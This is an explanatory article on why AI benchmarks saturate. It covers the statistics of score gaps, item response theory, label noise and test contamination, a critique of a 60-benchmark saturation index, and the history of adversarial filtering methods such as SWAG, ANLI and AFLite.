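# Harder AI benchmarks for stronger models: how they are built and which part is reported as the main score

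## Why a benchmark stops telling the best models apart

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to measure what AI models can do and to compare them. Usually a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the model's score is the average of these marks, called its accuracy. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands. Developers often publish a separate score for a named subset of the items, called a slice, such as the hardest items or the chemistry items. The headline slice is the one whose score people publish and compare first.

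When a new benchmark appears, the best models typically get a modest share of the items right and their scores spread out. Later they all score in the nineties, and the gaps between them are too small to mean much. This is called saturation. The top models are all so near the highest attainable score that the benchmark has lost its discriminative power among them, meaning its ability to show a real difference between two models beyond chance. Saturation can come quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming jobs from real software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

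Developers usually address this by finding harder items. They then have to choose whether to report the score on the hard part, the easier part or the whole benchmark as the main score. A little statistics helps with that choice.

### How big a gap has to be

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right. On a different hundred items of the same kind it might have got 77, or 84. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a huge imaginary pool of possible items, so that the score is an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical size of the miss. For right-or-wrong items, with accuracy p on n items, it is

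SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 80 out of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The 95% interval conventionally extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 72% to 88%.

Each model's score has its own standard error, and the standard error of the gap between two scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A small benchmark can therefore reliably separate two models only when the gap is large. HumanEval, a well-known set of Python programming problems, has 164 items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that for models scoring around 50% on it, a gap must reach 11 points to clear the usual threshold for statistical significance.

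Adding items reduces the error slowly. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items. The error also depends on p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end. On 1,000 items, a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, while a score of 95% has a standard error of 0.7. Scores near the top are therefore more precise, but the models are still harder to tell apart because the gaps between them shrink faster than the errors do.

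### Why items near fifty-fifty count most

To see how much faster, one needs a model of how success depends on ability and difficulty. Educational testing has had one for decades, item response theory (IRT). In the two-parameter version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the probability that a model with ability θ solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

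Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%, and a determines how steeply P rises around that point. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. When a = 1, each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

The curve is an S, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. A small advantage in ability therefore moves the success rate a good deal on items of middling difficulty and hardly at all on very easy or very hard ones. Statisticians measure this with item information. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is P(1 − P). Information is the slope squared divided by the variance, which leaves

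I = a²P(1 − P)

Item information peaks at a²/4, when P is one half. An item that a model solves 95% of the time provides 0.0475a², about a fifth as much. Information adds up across items, so a few good items can provide as much as many poor ones.

If two models differ in ability by 0.3 logits and both answer 1,000 equally difficult items with discrimination a = 1, how clearly their scores separate them depends heavily on how difficult those items are.

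| Chance that the weaker model solves each item | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Every row compares the same models, with the same real difference between them. The gap is almost certainly real at 50% but could easily be chance at 95%. 190 items at 50% provide as much item information as 1,000 at 95%. For this gap to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a benchmark would need about 340 items at 50% or about 2,100 at 95%.

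The bottom row shows the opposite failure, the floor effect, in which nearly every model scores about zero and nobody can rank them. Making the items harder improves the benchmark only until the models solve about half of them.

The example treats the two models' results as independent, which real results rarely are. Items on a real benchmark vary in difficulty, and models that learned from similar data tend to fail the same ones. An analyst can therefore estimate the gap more precisely by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each item and computing the standard error of those differences. Miller illustrates this with two invented models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems. The standard error of the gap is about 1.0 point if the overlap is ignored, but 0.7 with the paired comparison if the marks have a correlation of 0.5. By Wang's figures, pairing the results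 and averaging over many attempts together reduce the smallest detectable gap on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A careful analyst can thus distinguish models on a crowded benchmark more finely than the published scores do, but repeating the test reveals no difference on items that both models solve every time.

Setting a = 1 for every item is also a simplification. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that discrimination varies about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. Since information grows with a², an item with a = 2 gives as much information as four items with a = 1 at the same success rate. An item with a near zero gives almost none, because strong models do little better on it than weak ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination items have the wrong answer in the answer key. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice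 Subset* (2026) fitted the curve to part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The difficulties ran from −2.06 to 5.67 with a median of 0.41, so even that exam has many items of middling difficulty for the models in the sample. The median discrimination was 1.49.

The most useful test items change as models improve. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the most informative items shifted from the very easy at the start to the very hard at the end. Adaptive testing builds on this observation by picking items to suit each model. *SimGuide* (2026) shows the same drift in practice. It compares several ways of representing a user's preferences for an AI agent, and repeats five of those comparisons on the same items with three different models. The benchmark could tell the methods apart in all five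 comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, in three with GPT-4o, and in only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model.

### Wrong answers, leaked answers and practice

Top scores bunch together because of label noise as well as easy items. Label noise means wrong or ambiguous reference answers, which keep even a perfect model below 100%. If one item in ten has a wrong answer key, a perfect model scores about 90%, so models at 87% and 88% are only about two or three points below the maximum.

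Errors in a benchmark's problems can make it seem to have more room for improvement than it does. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, in which physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed problems in their own subfields. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the reviewers repaired 29 problems and dropped one. With the same grading procedure before and after, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 from 53.5% to 85.2%. The original benchmark seemed to leave the best model 39 points to gain, but the corrected version left only 13. Fifty problems are too few to say much about which of the two models is better.

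Sometimes the answer key is correct but the grading program makes a mistake. On another of the six, PHYBench, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader or the benchmark and four to the model. That ratio calls for some caution because the reviewers looked only at items that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They could therefore find unfair failures but no undeserved passes, and removing bad items from that group was bound to raise the score. The review of CMT-Benchmark was not restricted in this way, and its score still rose by 26 points.

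Label noise is a particular problem for developers who want harder items, because a wrong answer key makes an item look hard. If they keep whatever models fail, they will keep a lot of mistakes. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran 12 models on 23,250 items pooled from 18 benchmarks that test models on images. They hand-checked the 695 items that no model solved and found that 27.8% were defective. By contrast, they cite an average error rate of 3.3% in an earlier survey of ten well-known datasets.

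Faulty items can also push scores up. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the broken tasks. This is partly because some tests accept incomplete fixes, which human reviewers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have learned what the hidden tests require. OpenAI had already seen that problem in the older SWE-bench Verified, which it called "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after the audit.

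Contamination means that test items, or close copies, have got into a model's training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave four publicly available base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a test item from one of 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after the answer. Some of the models wrote out the next test items in order, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including the reference solutions and the original's misspelling "examble" in one of them, which is strong evidence that HumanEval was in its training data.

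When Qin and colleagues gave zero credit for every leaked item, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The adjusted score may be too low, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items without recalling the answers. The other models' scores may be too high, since a model that recites nothing may still have seen the test. In IRT terms, a leak flattens the item's curve because a model that remembers the answer gets it right whatever its ability. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) combine difficulty and exposure in a simple formula. They take an item's discriminating power, which is greatest when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and multiply it by 1 − z, where z runs from 0 for an unexposed item to 1 for a fully exposed one.

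Scores can also rise without a leak when developers optimise for a fixed test. They may train on similar problems, tune to the answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. To check for this, Qin and colleagues reran an earlier comparison on 89 programming tasks, using both the original tasks and versions with small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder, so it is weaker evidence than a model reciting the answer key.

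Practice and leakage are hard to tell apart. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro output all four ranges that the hidden tests check. According to an automatic judge, its output during ordinary work included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

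### When saturation is good news

A benchmark can also saturate because models have learned to do the task. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns saturation into a numerical index and sets two conditions for it. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling. Neither condition identifies the cause. If the benchmark was a valid test of a clearly defined skill, near-perfect scores mean that several models now have that skill, and whoever needs a model for that job can pick the cheapest. Saturation is then a problem only for someone who still wants to rank the models, or who takes the score as proof of more than the test items cover.

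Newly written items are the obvious way to tell whether a model has mastered a task or memorized the test. If it scores 96% on the old test and about the same on new items of the same kind, it can do the task. If its score drops by fifteen points, part of the old score came from something other than the ability to do the task.

Top models can also be indistinguishable while far below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They acknowledge that stagnation is hard to distinguish in practice from models reaching the ceiling, because reliable estimates of the ceiling are rare. At 61%, for example, CMT-Benchmark would have looked likely to remain useful for years.

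Very low scores do not last either. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, humans scored 100% on its small interactive worlds, which come with no instructions, and the best AI scored 0.26%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by early December, though only with a special test set-up. The benchmark could not rank models well in the spring because they all failed, and with that set-up it can no longer measure improvement in the best model, so it was useful only in the months between.

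The expected result of a very small, very hard test is failure, and an expected failure gives almost no information. Some people defend such tests because a single success would be so impressive, and Wang agrees in the case of a famous open problem, where one solution is enough. But after a few successes, the ordinary statistics apply again, and a test with under a hundred items is as noisy as any other of that size.

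### Where the harder items come from, and which score leads

A developer with a saturated benchmark can select the hard items it already has, pay experts to write new ones, or have a program generate them. Selection is the cheapest option, but it inherits every fault in the original pool. Expert-written items become more expensive as the best models improve, and Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises ever more steeply because fewer and fewer people can write useful ones. They assume this steepening in their model, though the assumption is plausible. A program can generate thousands of items cheaply, provided it can control their difficulty and get the answers right.

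Yuan and colleagues built MMGist by filtering a pool of 23,250 items down to 7,262. They first removed items that models could answer without seeing the image, then items with an average accuracy above 90% (49.7% of the pool before any filtering), and then defective items. They report that discrimination between models rose by 78%. They measure discrimination as the spread of the scores divided by the average score, so part of the increase comes from the lower average. The ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the old order and the new.

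This is a reason to be a little wary of using a hard slice as the main score. Suppose the two models 0.3 logits apart are tested on a benchmark with 800 items that the weaker one solves 95% of the time and 200 that it solves half the time. They score 86.0% and 88.5% on the whole benchmark, and 50.0% and 57.4% on the hard 200. The gap on the hard slice is about three times as large and looks far more decisive, but it is slightly weaker evidence of a difference. By the formulas above, the models are about 1.5 standard errors apart on the hard slice and 1.7 on the whole benchmark. The hard slice would need about 250 items to match the full benchmark, and for models much weaker than these two, the 800 easy items provide most of the information.

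## A study of 60 benchmarks: how common saturation is and what predicts it

Akhtar and colleagues applied their definition of saturation to 60 text-only benchmarks to find out how common saturation is and which design choices delay it, including whether keeping the test items secret helps. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

The study started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 documents, such as technical reports, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark qualified if it appeared in at least five of these documents and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a leaderboard with enough results. A search of 186 highly cited papers added two more. The team then looked for more benchmarks of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones, and 23 researchers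 recorded 14 properties of each benchmark.

The sample therefore consists of well-known benchmarks plus some that the team added for variety. The saturated share of this sample is not an estimate for AI benchmarks in general, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent widely used ones.

### The saturation index

For each benchmark, the index compares the best score on the leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

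R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the gap)

index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below that very low. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored from 98.2% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) to 99.2% (OpenAI's o3). This gap of five problems gives an index of 0.92.

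Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above. This is the study's best-known result.

However, the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. It uses the best observed score in place of the true ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. The 29 benchmarks therefore include both saturated ones and stagnated ones, on which higher scores are still possible. LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks, has an index of 0.99 although its best score is only about 79%.

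*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used the same index to compare types of task. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one showed high saturation. Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt does not contain, so no model can get full marks. That may be right, but scores from a single point in time cannot show whether a limit is permanent. Akhtar and colleagues' slides from June 2026 give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a temporary limit. Models were stuck on its grid puzzles until a new kind of model arrived.

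### What the square root does

The standard error in the index is not the usual one. Where the ordinary formula divides by the number of items, n, Akhtar and colleagues divide by n^0.5, its square root:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^0.5 )

They did this to keep test size from influencing the result too strongly. This treats a benchmark of 1,000 items as if it had 32, which makes its standard error 5.6 times as large.

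Whether the standard error is calculated with n or its square root can determine whether two scores count as clearly different or hard to tell apart. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth best scores 88%. With the square root, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, so R is 0.53 and the index is about 0.75, which is high saturation. With n, the standard error is 1.3 points, so R is 3.0 and the index is about 0.0001, which is very low saturation.

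Switching from n^0.5 to n multiplies R² by √n, so the paper's five worked cases are easy to redo. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with n^0.5 (as published) | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
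| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | about 0 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | about 0 (very low) |

Only LiveBench still shows high saturation with n itself.

Computing the index with n does not show that saturation is rare, because the best and worst of five equally able models will differ by luck alone. If their errors are independent, the average gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.07. Five equally able models would therefore usually count as showing low saturation when the index is computed with n, as MATH-500's top five do in the table. The cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9 are too strict for the ordinary standard error. The enlarged standard error partly compensates for this, but by an amount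 that depends on the size of the test.

The categories also conflict with the paper's significance rule, which treats the top models as statistically similar when R is below 1.96. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so the rule also treats the top models as similar for nearly everything in the "low saturation" category. The paper's example of a benchmark with strong discriminative power is Humanity's Last Exam, but its R is 1.23, so its top five models count as statistically similar under the rule.

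In Akhtar and colleagues' own sensitivity check, the order of the benchmarks held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept their category. So the index is a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more crowded at the top. The figure of 29 out of 60 is much less reliable because it depends on where the categories begin. Later papers tend to repeat it without that caveat. For instance, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites "nearly half of 60" benchmarks in its case for extracting more information from saturated items.

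### Do secret test items help?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data does not protect a benchmark. If models did well on public benchmarks because they had seen the items, private ones should have stayed useful for longer.

The comparison is too small to support that conclusion. The February 2026 preprint counts eight of the 60 benchmarks as private, and the conference version counts only four. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.35 across benchmarks, which is plausible for values spread between 0 and 1, then comparing four benchmarks with 56 can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.35 in the average index. That is a third of the scale, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

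Keeping test questions private might also help less than one would hope. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind ARC-AGI, scores models on private puzzles but believes that models are overfitting to them anyway, because they are so similar to the public ones. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during a test. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet it correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It had evidently learned the format from public material. ARC Prize does not know how much this raised the score.

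Leaks may also lift all models about equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 publicly released models did on 3,691 items from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of the same items. A model that has memorized an item rather than learned the skill should do worse on the paraphrase. The rankings on the two versions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect leaks, since one model that researchers had deliberately trained on test items fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It misses models that have memorized the paraphrases, but a second check with newly written items gave a similar ranking (correlation 0.972).

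These 47 models are fairly old, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They also differ widely in ability, which makes a high rank correlation easier to get than it would be among five models of similar ability. Newer models may be affected less evenly. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, giving leaked items zero credit changed the ranking of the base models.

A leak that reaches every model equally would still make a benchmark less useful. If 20% of the items leak and every model then gets those right, a 4-point gap between two models shrinks to 3.2 points. The ranking stays the same, but the top scores move closer together, which is what the saturation index measures. Keeping items secret could therefore slow saturation even if leaks never change a ranking, but whether it does so in practice is still an open question.

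### Answer formats, templates and languages

The evidence on answer formats is stronger. Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, with 31 on which models write their own answers. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between the two groups, which are of similar age. With the same assumed standard deviation, a comparison of groups this size would detect a difference of about 0.18 in the average index. Open answers might still help a little, but switching away from multiple choice is unlikely to extend a benchmark's useful life by much.

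Templates are patterns that a developer fills in with different names or numbers to make many items. The 14 benchmarks that use them did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46 (p = 0.10), but this doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, which Akhtar and colleagues attribute mostly to age, since the multilingual benchmarks are 16 months younger on average.

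### Age, size and expert authors

Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a single regression with all the main properties, and age and test size had the most consistent effects. The index was higher for older benchmarks and lower for those with larger test sets.

The result for size is partly built in, because the formula for the index includes the number of items, n. A larger benchmark gets a lower index even if its top scores are just as close together. For example, top scores of 92% and 88% give an index of 0.91 on 100 items, 0.75 on 1,000 and 0.41 on 10,000. This is statistically sound, since smaller gaps can be detected with more items. But the regression is not independent evidence that large benchmarks stay useful for longer. Testing that would require checking whether the gaps in percentage points are wider on large benchmarks or take longer to close.

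The raw trend with age is weak. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of 0.7 or more, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. If the groups are of similar size, this 12-point difference has a standard error of about 16 points, so it could easily be chance. The average index in the three age groups, from youngest to oldest, was 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls it suggestive. The 42.9% figure is more striking than the trend, because it means that the top models' scores were already close together, by this index, on more than four in ten of the newest benchmarks.

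The paper attributes the age effect to exposure, meaning that developers optimise against a fixed test for years and test items get into training data. That probably happens, but the study can't distinguish it from a simpler explanation. Older benchmarks tend to have easier items because they only had to be hard for the models of their time, and the regression doesn't include difficulty. The study also looks at each benchmark at only one point in time. How often a benchmark appears in developers' reports should matter if exposure is the cause, but it had almost no correlation with saturation (0.05).

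Developers also stop reporting scores on old benchmarks once the scores are no longer flattering or informative, so the top five on those leaderboards stops changing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores for MATH-500 or for MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It adds that developers may also omit scores because of cost or marketing. Whatever the reason, the index for such a benchmark describes an earlier generation of models.

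Expert-designed benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues single out ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples, based on leaderboard data from around late 2025. But the crowdsourced benchmarks are older as a group, so a fair comparison is difficult. Expert design also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will resist saturation. The paper lists both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as expert-designed, and GPQA Diamond's top five scores, from 82.9% to 87.7%, give it a saturation index above 0.8.

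Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers could delay saturation by updating a benchmark continually or by collecting items that current models get wrong. This is sensible, but it isn't based on their 60 cases. Their examples are Dynabench, which is not in the sample, and BIG-Bench, which they excluded because it had too few leaderboard results. LiveBench, which is updated regularly, has the highest index of the five cases in the table. The sample includes HellaSwag and ANLI, whose developers used models' mistakes to find hard items, but the study does not compare such benchmarks with the rest.

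## Adversarial filtering: keeping only the items a chosen model gets wrong

The most direct way to make a benchmark harder is to collect items that current models get wrong. The filter model is the model whose errors determine which items are included. Older papers call it the adversary, hence the name adversarial filtering. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes filtering a pool of finished items from a "model-in-the-loop" procedure. To filter a pool, the developer runs the filter model on it and discards the items the model gets right. With a model in the loop, a person writes an item, immediately sees whether the model gets it right, and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong.

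### From SWAG to Dynabench

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering with 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives the start of a caption and four endings, one from the real caption and three written by a language model. Machine-written text has a recognisable style, so a model might spot the human ending without understanding the scene. To prevent this, the team generated 1,023 wrong endings per question and trained a combination of four simple classifiers to find the real one from style alone. Where the classifiers found it easily, a program swapped in wrong endings that fooled them, and it repeated this until their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. On the resulting questions, people got 88% right and the best models got under 60%.

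BERT, a language model from Google, soon scored over 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, so it was mostly using stylistic cues that the simple classifiers had missed. They built a replacement, *HellaSwag*, with a better text generator and with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the filter. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best of any model tested. This is only weak evidence that filtering is fair to the filter model, because BERT-Large was also the strongest model they had, and they had no equally strong model from another family to compare it with.

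*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a benchmark for natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a claim and decides whether the claim is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The best models scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI, the standard datasets for this task. For ANLI, crowdworkers received a passage and a label and had to write a claim that fitted the label but that the model would label incorrectly. BERT-Large was the filter in the first round. The next two rounds used groups of RoBERTa models (Facebook's improved version of BERT), with one picked at random for each turn.

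BERT scored 0% on the first round's test, by design, while a RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6%. On the third round, which people had written to fool RoBERTa models, BERT scored 28.8% and RoBERTa 22.1%, even though this RoBERTa was not one of the filter models and was better than BERT on both standard datasets. With 1,200 items, that gap is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both scores were below the roughly 33% expected from guessing at random among the three labels.

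ANLI also shows that many apparent model errors are really faults in the item. Over the three rounds, the filter models' labels differed from the writer's on 18.5% of the claims, but other people confirmed the writer's label for only about half of these, or 9.5% of all claims.

For each of three filter models, Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 reading-comprehension questions that the model got wrong. They then retrained each model on its original training data with a different random seed. The original models got no answers exactly right, by design, but the retrained ones got between 11.6% and 18.9% right on the test questions, so part of the difficulty was specific to the original training run.

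*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a website where people write items that a current model gets wrong but another person gets right. It began with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. The main score on its leaderboards combined the hard items with other test data. For inference, the score drew on SNLI, MNLI and all three ANLI rounds, and the people in charge of each task set the weights (*Dynaboard*, 2021).

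### What a filtered score measures

Some simple arithmetic shows why BERT and RoBERTa changed places. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 items right, and a developer keeps only the 200 that it missed. On these items, any other model's score is

score = 1 − (mistakes it shares with A) / (A's mistakes)

Mistakes on the other 800 items no longer count.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 items | Mistakes shared with A | Score on the filtered 200 |
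|---|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 100 | 50% |
| C | 90% | 100 | 50% |

A and B are equally good overall, but B looks far better on the filtered items. C makes half as many mistakes as B overall but only ties with it on the filtered items, because A also makes all of C's mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that adversarial filtering rewards models that are "different without being better". A developer could even raise a new model's score by avoiding the filter model's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes. They also point out that filtering can remove all the items that test a skill the filter model has mastered, and then the benchmark can't measure whether a new model has that skill.

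They would rather have ordinary test sets that are larger, harder and better checked. However, these sets need many more items once models are very good. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is a more elaborate way to filter a finished pool. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, wanted to remove items that models can answer from superficial cues. SNLI has plenty of these, since a RoBERTa model that sees only the claim, and never the passage, still gets 72% right. The procedure runs as follows:

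1. Train the filter model on a small sample of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that sample aside. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a weak classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the answer from the representation. Have it predict the answers to the held-out items.
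4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random splits, typically 64.
5. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct held-out predictions for it divided by the number of all held-out predictions for it.
6. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a threshold such as 0.75.
7. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

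If an item is held out in 40 of the 64 splits and the classifiers get it right 34 of those 40 times, its score is 0.85 and it can be removed.

A linear classifier can do little reasoning of its own, so a high score means that the answer is already easy to extract from the filter model's representation. The item may contain a giveaway, or the filter model may be able to solve it without one. AFLite cannot distinguish these cases, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove items that are simply easy.

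Adversarial filtering makes datasets harder. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when it was trained and tested on filtered data, while training on a random sample of the same size lowered its accuracy by only about four points. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. There is some evidence that filtering removes real shortcuts, because models trained on a filtered version of SNLI did better on several outside tests. On one part of HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%.

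The choice of filter also changed the gaps between models. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.3 points on the original SNLI, by 9.6 points on the version filtered with BERT, and by 5.6 points on the version filtered with RoBERTa.

### The experiment with 18 filter models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this by filtering four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then running all 18 models on every filtered version. The datasets were MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The models ranged from small relatives of BERT to versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

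They wanted to filter only the evaluation items, without letting those items influence the filter. So they ran AFLite on the training data as usual, and in each round they also used the same weak classifiers to predict the answers to the evaluation items. They then removed every evaluation item with a predictability score of 0.75 or more, with no limit per round. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the evaluation items. They trained the models under test separately on the unfiltered training data and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

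Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% (guessing gives about 33%). Scores on the two commonsense datasets fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. Stronger filters generally made the items harder for all but a few of the weakest models, which did slightly better as the filters improved.

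The ranking of the models depended on which model did the filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters badly disrupted the ranking. On the commonsense datasets, better models still tended to score higher, but the exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues offer a benign explanation for some of this. When the remaining items are so hard that every model is close to guessing, small random differences decide the ranking (the floor effect again). On MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were roughly 0.6 points apart on average. With 1,000 items, the gap between two such scores would have a standard error of about 2 points, so many neighbours would swap places by chance.

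When models were tested on items that their own base model had filtered, they almost always fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model rose. Noise alone would have moved some of the weaker and middling models up, so it does not explain the penalty for the filter model. The tested models shared only the pretrained base with the filter, so the bias extends to close relatives of the filter model.

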